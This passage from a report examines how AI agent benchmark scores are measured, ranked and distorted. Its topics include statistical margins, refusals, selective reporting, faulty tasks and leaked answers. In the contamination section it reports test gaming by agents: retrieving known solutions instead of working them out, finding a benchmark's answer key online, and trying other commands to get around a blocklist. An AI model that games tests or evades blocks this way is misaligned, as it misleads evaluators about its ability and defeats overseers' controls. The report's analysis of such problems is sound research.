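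For web browsing and operating systems, Wang's team lengthened only the tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the first drop in performance look steeper than it was.

The team also used an AI judge to sort the failures. It attributed 72.5% to problems during the run, such as poor plans and misread instructions, and 27.5% to forgotten constraints, limited memory or false assumptions. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence is limited because the main breakdown is by field rather than by length, and the two models they tested were already well behind the best ones. The judge's labels also describe what went wrong without establishing the cause.

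### Objections and METR's answers

The professionals METR hires are skilled, but they don't know the project. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for such an employee and recommends picturing a new hire or freelancer instead. Counting only successful attempts makes the times too short, because a task that half the people fail is longer than the successful times suggest.

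*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much problems with the human times matter. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

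However, an error that varies with task length could change the trend. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the longest tasks would look shorter than they were, and progress would appear slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Another objection is that agents' ability in software may be a poor guide to their ability in other work. METR replies that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a horizon isn't very informative unless the time a task takes people predicts whether agents succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos, and that Mertens and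 colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant work.

Even in software, equal steps on the scale don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may be different for longer tasks, though they don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's estimates.

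Critics also object that people read too much into the chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the chart's admirers often suggest that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can automate any job. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't check. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automated scoring.

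## How scores become a ranking, and how rankings are reported

A benchmark's leaderboard usually sorts agents by a single number. As of 25 November 2026, according to Snorkel AI, the top three agents on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam were GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. This version has 122 tasks, so first place passed 58 tasks and third place passed 57.

### Luck in the tasks and luck in the run

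Such a score depends partly on chance. Another 122 tasks from the same trades would have suited some agents better, and an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.475 and *n* = 122, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate on similar work could plausibly be from 39% to 56%. Even this range assumes the tasks are a random sample of such work, which they aren't.

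The formula fails for very low scores. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues list several agents at 2.6% on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, which is one pass in 38 tasks. The formula gives 2.6% plus or minus 5.1 points, a range that extends below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate *q* for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors of *q*, where the standard error is calculated from *q*. For one pass in 38, it runs from about 0.5% to 13.5%. For no passes, it runs from zero to about 9%, so the tier can't separate an agent that scored 2.6% from one that scored 0%.

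Sun's team tested some agents three times on the same tasks to measure how much scores vary by chance between runs. The standard deviation of the mean score was usually 1 to 3 points, and 5 in one case. They repeated only some configurations because of the expense.

Repeats also do less than one might hope. If *T* is the variance of an agent's true success rate from task to task, *R* is the average variance from run to run on the same task, and the agent attempts each of *n* tasks *k* times, then

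variance of the score = (*T* + *R*/*k*)/*n*

Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, which is roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours. With 122 tasks, the standard error of its score is 4.5 percentage points after one run and 3.9 after five. More runs could not bring it below 3.7 points unless the developers also added tasks.

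If the aim is to rank agents on these particular tasks, *T* drops out and only random variation between runs matters. For the same agent, that variation contributes 2.6 points with one run and 1.2 with five. With one run each, the highest and lowest scores of four equally good agents would be about 5 points apart on average, which is more than the 3.3 points between the top four on 23 November.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

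Mercor publishes a margin beside each score on APEX-Agents. These were the leaders in late September 2026:

| Model | Mean score | Published margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | ±5.1 |

The margins are probably 95% intervals, because they are too wide to be standard errors. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.755 can't have a standard deviation above 0.43, so with 240 tasks the standard error can't exceed 2.8 points.

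The ranges for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 overlap almost entirely. If each model had done a separate set of tasks, it would be fair to call them tied, because the margin on the difference would be √(4.7² + 4.9²), or 6.8 points, against a lead of 2.0.

But both models did the same tasks. If a task is unusually hard, both tend to score badly on it, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The margin on the difference is therefore

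√(4.7² + 4.9² − 2 × *r* × 4.7 × 4.9)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. At *r* = 0.8 the margin is 3.0 points, and at 0.95 it is 1.5. Sonnet's lead would be larger than the margin only if *r* were above about 0.91. That is high for two different models, so the lead is probably not established, but the published margins alone can't settle it.

In an invented example, agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 52.

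| | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both pass | Both fail | Chance of so large a gap between equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 8 | 0 | 52 | 40 | 0.8% |
| Case 2 | 28 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 31% |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which the agents agree and calculates how often a fair coin would split the others at least this unevenly. A leaderboard would publish 60% and 52% in both cases, even though A is almost certainly better in case 1 and its lead in case 2 could easily be luck.

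Readers need each agent's result on each task to tell the two cases apart. Sun's team charts these results in its paper's appendix, but most leaderboards give only totals.

### One attempt, several attempts or every attempt

Most rankings use pass@1, the share of tasks an agent is expected to pass on a single attempt. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the share on which all *k* succeed.

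Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of passing on every attempt at any task, while another always passes the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. With three attempts, the first agent has a pass@3 of 93.6% (1 − 0.4³) but a pass^3 of only 21.6% (0.6³). The second scores 60% on both.

Pass@*k* suits work where results are easy to check. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can let the agent try three times and keep whichever version passes. Pass^*k* suits work that recurs without close supervision, such as monthly payroll, where one success in three is not enough.

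### Weights and refusals in GDPx

When a benchmark covers several fields, its developers must also decide how much each field counts. GDPx has eleven domains. If they count equally, each makes up about 9.1% of the overall score, and an 11-point gain in one domain raises the overall score by one point.

On 2 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Kan and colleagues' ranking with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. A 12-point difference in a single domain would be enough to produce Opus's 1.1-point lead. Each domain has about 19 tasks, so different results on two or three of them could have reversed the order of the top two.

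Rankings also depend on which tasks are blocked for safety reasons. AI companies use safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Kan and colleagues found that these classifiers sometimes stop models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task scores zero. Suppose one model is blocked on every task in these three domains and scores 16% in each of the other eight, while a second model scores 12% in all eleven. The first model's overall score is 11.6% (16 × 8/11), so it ranks below the second despite scoring higher in the eight domains it could attempt.

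For this reason, GDPx has two leaderboards. The main one covers all eleven domains, and the other leaves out the three in which classifiers intervene. Kan and colleagues think either could be called correct. The argument for counting refusals is that they limit what a customer can do with the model. A security team, for example, gets no benefit from skills that a classifier keeps it from using. But a refusal doesn't show how well the model would have done the work, so counting it as a failure seems unfair if the purpose is to measure intelligence.

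Both arguments are sound, because they concern different questions. But dropping the three domains also discards the tasks that models did attempt there, including any that showed a strength. It would be more informative to keep all eleven domains and report the share of tasks each model passed, failed and refused. Domain scores already give buyers some of this information. For example, Kan's team concluded that Muse Wonder Full, a version of Meta's model, was the best available for cybersecurity in early November, although it ranked fourth overall.

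Kan's team has also changed the second leaderboard since the launch, switching it to partial credit for the 26 November results. They wanted more information from the very hard finance and law tasks, which the main board grades as pass or fail. A model's position can now differ between the two boards because of refusals, the grading rule or both.

By then GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place on the main board with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score was still 10.9%, but it had dropped from second to fifth, just ahead of the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 10.1%. The best score had risen by 7.3 points in 24 days.

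Part of OpenAI's improvement may come from fewer refusals. Kan's team found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers were weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, though the model itself now declined some tasks that the classifiers used to block. Fewer refusals can hardly explain all of the improvement, because the model would have had to gain about 36 points in each of those three domains to raise the overall score from 9.6% to 19.3% through them alone. OpenAI also led the board that excludes those domains.

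Some of the gaps are less certain. If all 206 tasks were pass-or-fail and counted equally, the margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's score would be about 5 points. Its lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore probably real, but a paired comparison is needed to confirm its lead over Fable 5.2. Carbon and Neon differ by the equivalent of fewer than two tasks.

Kan's team defend their ranking partly by comparing it with people's experience of using the models. At the launch, they were pleased that it matched their own impressions. Later in November, many users on social media praised Neon and criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, contrary to the ranking, and the team replied that most of those users weren't working on hard enough problems. They may be right, but impressions can't serve as a check on the benchmark if the team counts agreement as support and treats any disagreement as the users' mistake.

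### Cost as a second axis

A ranking by score alone ignores cost, so GDPx also plots each model's score against its average cost per task. The models worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other model scores at least as well for less money. Kan and colleagues describe a frontier in early November with Opus 5.5 at the expensive end, OpenAI's models in the middle, and GPT-6 Luna and a DeepSeek model competing at the cheap end. By 26 November, nearly all the models on the frontier were OpenAI's.

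Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first version of Agents' Last Exam gives an estimated cost for nearly every run. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of passes out of 152 tasks. The last column of this table also includes an assumed $50 of a professional's time to check each deliverable, good or bad.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Cost of full run | Cost per passed task | Cost per passed task with review |
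|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 38 | $21 | $0.55 | $201 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code | 45 | $91 | $2 | $171 |
| GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 49 | $318 | $6 | $162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $1,340 | $23 | $154 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 39 | $4,340 | $111 | $306 |

Fable 5 passed one more task than Luna and cost about 200 times as much. Snorkel AI cautions that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during the test. The comparison may therefore understate the full model's ability, but it would still be accurate for customers who received the same variant.

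The review column changes the order. Luna is by far the cheapest if checking is free, but three in four of its deliverables fail, so someone has to check them all to find the usable ones. Once a review costs more than about $16, which many professionals charge for ten minutes, Opus 5.5 is cheaper per usable result. For work that needs expert checking, a higher pass rate can therefore be worth more than a lower price, and a chart of model costs alone will tend to make cheap models look better than they are.

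### Agents' Last Exam in the headlines

Press coverage of Agents' Last Exam has reported success rates of about 26%, 2.6% and 0%. All three are real results, but for different tasks and agents.

The highest score comes from the full public set. Tearsheet's *3 Data points that are resetting expectations for AI, treasury, and payments* reports that OpenAI's Codex, the best system, completed 26.2% of assignments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, from 24 July 2026, rounds the same result to about one in four. The 26.2% matches neither of the main published sources. Sun and colleagues give GPT-5.5 in Codex a full pass rate of 24.0%, while Snorkel AI's archived board lists 26.6%. The 26.2% probably comes from an update between those two. A Russian news report from June, *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), also gives 24.0%.

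The other two figures are for the 38 tasks in the hardest tier. In a post reproduced on the site Backlist, the benchmark's team announced that top agents pass 2.6% of these tasks. In the October version of the paper, four of the 15 main combinations of model and harness passed one task in this tier, and the other 11 passed none. Antipov reported the scores of zero, naming Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini CLI.

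| Figure | Tasks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 24.0% to 26.6% | Full public set | Full pass rate of GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| 2.6% | Hardest tier | Highest full pass rate among the main combinations |
| Below 1% | Hardest tier | Average full pass rate of the main combinations |
| 0% | Hardest tier | Full pass rate of most combinations, including GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| 11.2% | Hardest tier | Mean score of GPT-5.5 in Codex, with partial credit |

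The average is about 0.7%, so reading 2.6% as the average overstates it nearly fourfold. "Top agents" is also misleading, because GPT-5.5 in Codex ranked first overall but passed nothing in this tier.

PYMNTS's headline has a similar problem, because its figure of three failed tasks in four was for the best agent. The average full pass rate across the 15 combinations was 16.7%, or five failures in six. The best result had also improved before the article appeared. On 15 July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre behind the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had passed 30.6% of tasks, with a mean score of 53.6 out of 100. An editor could have described that run as failing seven tasks in ten or as scoring more than half marks.

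Tearsheet's heading wrongly states that 26.2% of AI agents completed one assignment in four. The figure is a share of tasks, not of agents.

The zeros are now out of date as well. On Snorkel AI's archived board, Opus 5.5 has passed six of the 38 hardest tasks (15.8%), and GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 have passed five each. Fable 5's score on this tier has also changed, from 0% in the paper to 7.9% (three tasks) on the board. Its cost and running time differ too, which suggests that somebody ran the test again.

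The best full pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 47.5% in late November, but the benchmark changed version between those dates. Several agents appear on both the old board and Snorkel AI's board for version 1.1. With no change of model, GPT-6 Astra in Codex rose from 34.2% to 42.6%, Kimi K3 in Kimi Code from 28.3% to 35.2%, and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code from 38.2% to 43.4%. The new set of tasks therefore seems to be easier for current agents, and may account for 5 to 8 points of the 23.5-point increase.

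The leaderboard pages can be inconsistent. As of 23 November, the version 1.1 page had a chart of the best result in each harness, which showed 23% for ALE-Claw, but the table on the same page listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% in that harness. The chart was evidently left over from the old version.

### Which results developers publish

AI companies also report their own scores on Agents' Last Exam when they release a model. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page collects these scores, which don't all measure the same thing. The table shows some of them beside Snorkel AI's results for version 1.1.

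| Model | Developer's figure, October 2026 | What the figure measures | Full pass rate, version 1.1 | Mean score, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.0% | Apparently mean score, version 1 | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | Apparently full pass rate, version 1.1 | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.5% | Full pass rate | 40.2% | 69.0% |

Kimi 3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra on both measures when the two are on the same board, although Terra appears to be 17 points ahead in the developers' figures. OpenAI's figure must be a mean score, because no agent on the archived version 1 board had a pass rate above 38.2%, while GPT-6 Astra's mean score there was 59.3%.

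Google has used both measures. In October it gave Argon's full pass rate in ALE-Claw, the benchmark's own harness. In November it reported 75.8% for another entry, an averaged score from Google's Antigravity harness. Google disclosed the change in its methodology notes, but a reader who saw only the two headline numbers would think performance had almost doubled. LLM Reference makes a similar mistake on its page, which gives a trend of +32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November. That is exactly the difference between Moonshot's 43.2% for Kimi and Google's 75.8%.

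A developer's choice of harness can also raise its model's reported score. On the archived board, MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 29.6% in Claude Code and 27.0% in Codex, and according to LLM Reference, MiniMax's announcement used the 29.6%. The difference is small, and a developer may reasonably want to show its model under good conditions. But if MiniMax picks the better of two scores while each rival has a score from only one harness, MiniMax gets an extra chance at a lucky result.

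The choice of benchmarks gives developers much more freedom. Suppose two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, and each has an even chance of winning any one of them. The probability that a given model wins at least three is 94.5%, so its developer can nearly always announce three wins and leave out the other results.

Real leaderboards offer this kind of choice. On Snorkel AI's site in late November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 on a test of changes to open-source code, Gemini 4 Argon on a test of revenue operations, Grok 4.6 on a test of financial workflows, and Muse Wonder on a test of manufacturing decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta could each truthfully claim a first place. The models may well have different strengths, but readers can't tell whether they do from an announcement that mentions only first places.

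Customers want to compare new models with old ones, so developers keep reporting tests that their rivals report. Kan and colleagues observe that GDPval and its derivatives remain the most popular general-purpose benchmarks in major release announcements, more than a year after GDPval came out. This demand for comparison makes it harder for developers to report results selectively, but it also keeps older tests in use after better ones exist.

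### Benchmarks with an interested owner

Few of these benchmarks belong to an organisation with no stake in the results. OpenAI built GDPval, which ranks models that OpenAI sells. Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Snorkel AI supply AI companies with data or expert labour, and each owns, co-owns or funds at least one of the benchmarks. Agents' Last Exam, which Antipov called independent, is run from a university, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge financial and credit support from Snorkel AI, which also hosts a leaderboard for it. SemiAnalysis doesn't sell models, but some of the partners that wrote GDPx's tasks make training environments for AI agents as a business.

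Benchmark owners gain from different results. A model developer gains if its own models score well. A data company gains if every model scores badly in a field where it has experts to offer, because low scores suggest a need for more training data. It may also gain if its customers' models then improve on its benchmark. Either kind of owner can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing which tasks to include, how strictly to grade them or which number to put in the headline.

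The record so far gives no reason to dismiss such benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval paper reported that the top model was a competitor's, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Owners also have the money and contacts to recruit experts, which university teams often lack. The benchmarks differ in how much outsiders can check. Mercor has released the tasks and code for APEX-Agents, so another laboratory can rerun them. For Agents' Last Exam, anyone can inspect the public tasks and their grading programs. AA-Briefcase keeps all its tasks private, which protects them from leaks but means outsiders must rely on what the owner reports.

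### What belongs beside a score

A usable version of the PYMNTS headline would give the model, harness, date, benchmark version, set of tasks, measure, uncertainty and cost. It could read, "In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness earned full credit on 24.0% of the 152 public tasks in version 1 of Agents' Last Exam, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 31%, at an API cost of about $570." Leaving out the harness alone can make a score almost meaningless, as ARC Prize's results of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra show.

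The developers should add the reasoning-effort setting, the number of runs, and the share of tasks that the model or its safety filters refused. They should also state who ran the test and who paid for it. For a claim that one agent beats another, the most useful addition is a file with both agents' results on every task. Publishing it takes almost no extra work, because the developers already needed those results to calculate the score, and it would let readers check a one-task lead.

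## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and unearned scores

A published score can mislead even when it comes with all of these details. A faulty task can cause good work to fail or bad work to pass. The answer may have been in the agent's training data, or the agent may find it online during the test. The agent may also satisfy the grader without doing the job. Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score, whereas leaked answers and shortcuts nearly always raise it.

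### Tasks that fail good work or pass bad work

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark developers. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the work, explains the checklist's two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the developers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved.

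Well-known benchmarks have failed both. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. This is probably because some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, so the right response leaves the booking unchanged. A grader that checks only the booking can't distinguish a correct refusal from no response. An agent that tries to help but makes mistakes could score below 38%. In WebArena, the AI judge made errors on problems as simple as whether 45 plus 8 equals 63.

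APEX-Agents also had a grading fault. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. If a client asks whether a contract clause is enforceable, a memo that supports both answers is little use. This correction alone should have lowered scores, so the rise in the benchmark's best results during 2026 must have other causes.

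Other faults are hard to see without reading the grading code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a programming task in which the agent must convert a table of contents into text. The instructions show one space at the start of each line, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

### How common the faults are

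That example comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks built from the history of real software projects. OpenAI had earlier stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the original SWE-bench that software engineers had screened for faults. OpenAI found that the subset rejected some correct solutions and was contaminated, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the replacement. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after its own audit.

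The audit began with an automated filter that examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. In OpenAI's first review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each one several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

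OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- tests that insist on details the instructions don't mention
- instructions that leave out a requirement nobody could reasonably infer
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes
- instructions that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour

The engineers reported tests that check too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI investigators. This fault is easy to overlook because the agent passes and nobody has a reason to investigate.

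OpenAI sells models, so it benefits if people blame low scores on the test. But other audits have found similar fault rates. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, examines Terminal-Bench 2.0. Epoch AI audited its own FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Tech Jacks Solutions reports the share of problems with errors, and backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* covers the effect on scores.

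| Benchmark | Share of tasks with faults | What happened after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 27.4% to 34.1% | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31% (28 of 89) | Scores rose by up to 12 points, with little change in ranking |
| FrontierMath, original version | About 42% | Scores rose, with broadly similar rankings |

These faults occurred despite considerable effort. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. Experts who write tasks tend to leave out things they take for granted, and a reviewer from the same field may fill in the missing details without noticing. Some faults appear only after release, when a change in outside software breaks a task that depends on it.

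A task's source can also make it faulty. OpenAI notes that the problem reports behind SWE-bench Pro came out of long discussions between programmers, and that the tests checked one particular change. Neither was written as a self-contained exam. The Remote Labor Index uses past freelance projects, which carry the same risk.

Published fault rates mostly concern programming and mathematics, where an auditor can run the code or check the proof. The nearest figure for office work comes from Mercor, which found a minor problem in 10% of repeated APEX-Agents tasks. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks more widely. Stewart (2026) announced the programme in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 October, and two weeks later Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported new results there, with one benchmark rated "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four verdicts are too few to estimate how common flawed benchmarks are, but they give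 some support to the complaint about unfair tasks made by Kan and colleagues, who cite Epoch AI for it.

Auditors can find many faults without reading every task. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* described a method that finds questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model explain what might be wrong with them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had real flaws, so flagged questions are usually worth reviewing. The figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

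Two easier checks would catch some of the worst cases. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and the expert's own solution should get full marks.

### A ceiling that looks like a limit of ability

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible because a necessary file is missing, and the other 90 are sound. Even a perfect agent can score only 90%. If *p* is an agent's success rate on the sound tasks, its published score is 0.9 × *p*.

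| Success on sound tasks | Published score | Share of failures due to impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 18% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

An agent that improves from 95% to 99% on the sound tasks has eliminated four-fifths of its real failures, but its published score rises by less than four points. On a chart of the best scores over time, progress would seem to stall just below 90%. Agents fail the last tenth of the tasks only because a file is missing, but a reader could easily conclude that those tasks require a skill that AI lacks.

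The last column shows that when agents score 45%, most failures are due to the agents, but near the ceiling, nearly all are due to faults in the benchmark. Anyone who sees scores level off should therefore read the remaining failed tasks before drawing conclusions about the agents.

Tasks that accept anything create a floor in the same way. If a share *u* of the tasks rejects all work and a share *g* accepts all work, then

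score = *g* + (1 − *u* − *g*) × *p*

With *u* at 10% and *g* at 5%, scores can range only from 5% to 90%, and a real difference of 20 points between two agents shows up as 17. Faults of this kind shrink the gaps between agents without changing their order, which may be why rankings hardly moved when developers corrected Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath. For 19 agents on Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. A faulty benchmark may therefore still be good enough for a buyer who only wants to know which agent is better, as long as the agents aren't close together, but it may badly mislead someone who wants to know how much of the work agents can do.

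In real benchmarks, unlike in this example, agents can pass some faulty tasks. Almost a third of Terminal-Bench tasks had faults, but the fixes raised no agent's score by more than 12 points, so agents must already have passed many of the faulty tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's investigators called 200 tasks broken. If all 200 had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above 72.6%. Even if models always passed the tasks with overly lenient tests, the limit would be 76.7%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed some of the tasks that were called broken for other reasons.

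Models passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or wrong. They may have guessed the unstated requirement, perhaps from similar code nearby, or known the original solution.

### Answers in the training data and on the web

The original solutions to tasks taken from open-source projects are often public. A model may have trained on them, or an agent may find them during the test. Both are forms of contamination, and both can let the agent pass without the ability the task was supposed to test.

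A review by Cursor in June 2026 suggests that the effect can be very large. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Cursor had an AI model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If the agent had passed 80% of the tasks, for example, it would have worked out its own solutions to only about 30% of them. That would be a minimum for its ability, because it might have solved some of the other tasks without retrieving the answer. An AI reviewer's labels also contain mistakes.

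Agents sometimes look for the answers to the test. In March 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and found some in which the model had worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key from the internet. Two of the 18 attempts succeeded. Designers of earlier benchmarks had little reason to worry that a test-taker could identify the test from its questions.

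Contamination through training is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in a run's log. Reusing old material makes it more likely. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% of them reused existing benchmarks or exams.

Testing the same skill on material the model can't have seen can show whether a score depends on memorised answers. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI did this with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game that came out nearly a decade ago and that models have learned a lot about. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs on the original game and 35% on the sequel, which was released this year. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on memorised advice should have done poorly on the new game. A benchmark of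 professional work could do the same with tasks based on a new tax year or a newly revised building code.

### When the future has already happened

GDPval has a less obvious leak. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its tasks are to be answered from the viewpoint of a past date. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still ahead. Over half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research, so an agent tested in 2026 can look up the energy prices that the professional who wrote the report used as the standard presumably had to forecast.

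Five per cent of the public set is about 11 tasks. Even if hindsight turned all of them from losses into wins, a model's score would rise by only 5 points, and other models tested at the same time would benefit too. The effect therefore matters most when comparing a model with human experts or with models tested in 2025, and it will grow as more tasks become out of date.

Web access can make a task harder as well. Brand and Burnham found dead links in two public tasks. They tested only whether each link opened, so other pages may have changed or lost the information the task requires. Developers could avoid both problems by saving the relevant pages and letting agents search only that copy, although the agents would then not have to cope with the whole web.

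### Blocklists, private tasks and rotation

The simplest way to keep agents from finding answers on the web is a blocklist. The Remote Labor Index has one because some of the freelancers' finished work is online. A blocklist works only if it covers every copy, and Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other sites may host the same files. Agents may also try to get around it. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands.

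A private pool also protects against contamination through training. Developers publish a few tasks to show what the work is like and keep the rest secret. In Agents' Last Exam, about 90% of the instances are private. Developers can also compare scores on the two sets to check for leaks. If a model does much better on public tasks than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. Matching tasks by difficulty is necessary in Agents' Last Exam because the public set contains all of the hardest tasks.

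To test a commercial model, the benchmark's developers usually have to send even a private task's instructions and input files to the company that runs the model. They can keep the reference answer on their own computers, but the task stays private only if the company doesn't train on what it receives.

Sun and colleagues plan to combine the private pool with rotation, periodically moving private tasks into the public set and replacing the public tasks they retire. If model companies do learn the public tasks, those tasks will count toward scores only until they are retired. But a rotation can also change scores by making the benchmark easier or harder, and version 1.1 seems to have been easier.

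Benchmark developers have weighed these risks differently. Nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private, whereas Mercor published every task in the original APEX-Agents. Models released since January 2026 could have been trained on those tasks. There is no direct evidence that such training explains the rise in scores, but it is difficult to rule out without comparable private tasks.

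### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct a benchmark's faulty tasks if they can't read them. A critic could challenge SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it because hundreds of its tasks were public. If a private benchmark had the same faults, its published scores would be lower, and readers would attribute that to the models.

In one round of reviews, Epoch AI rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", but couldn't reach a verdict on four others because it lacked information.

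Outside scrutiny also requires more than published tasks. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, question-and-answer benchmarks. None of the eight fully identified the software environment the agents had worked in. Without that information, another laboratory that gets a different score can't tell whether the agent, the environment or the grader has changed. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain.

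Rotation makes secrecy less of a problem, because outsiders can inspect each private task once it becomes public, but by then the task may have affected rankings for months. A developer could also give independent auditors confidential access to the private pool and publish the share of tasks they find faulty. This would keep the answers secret and tell readers roughly what the highest achievable score is.

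### Passing without doing the work

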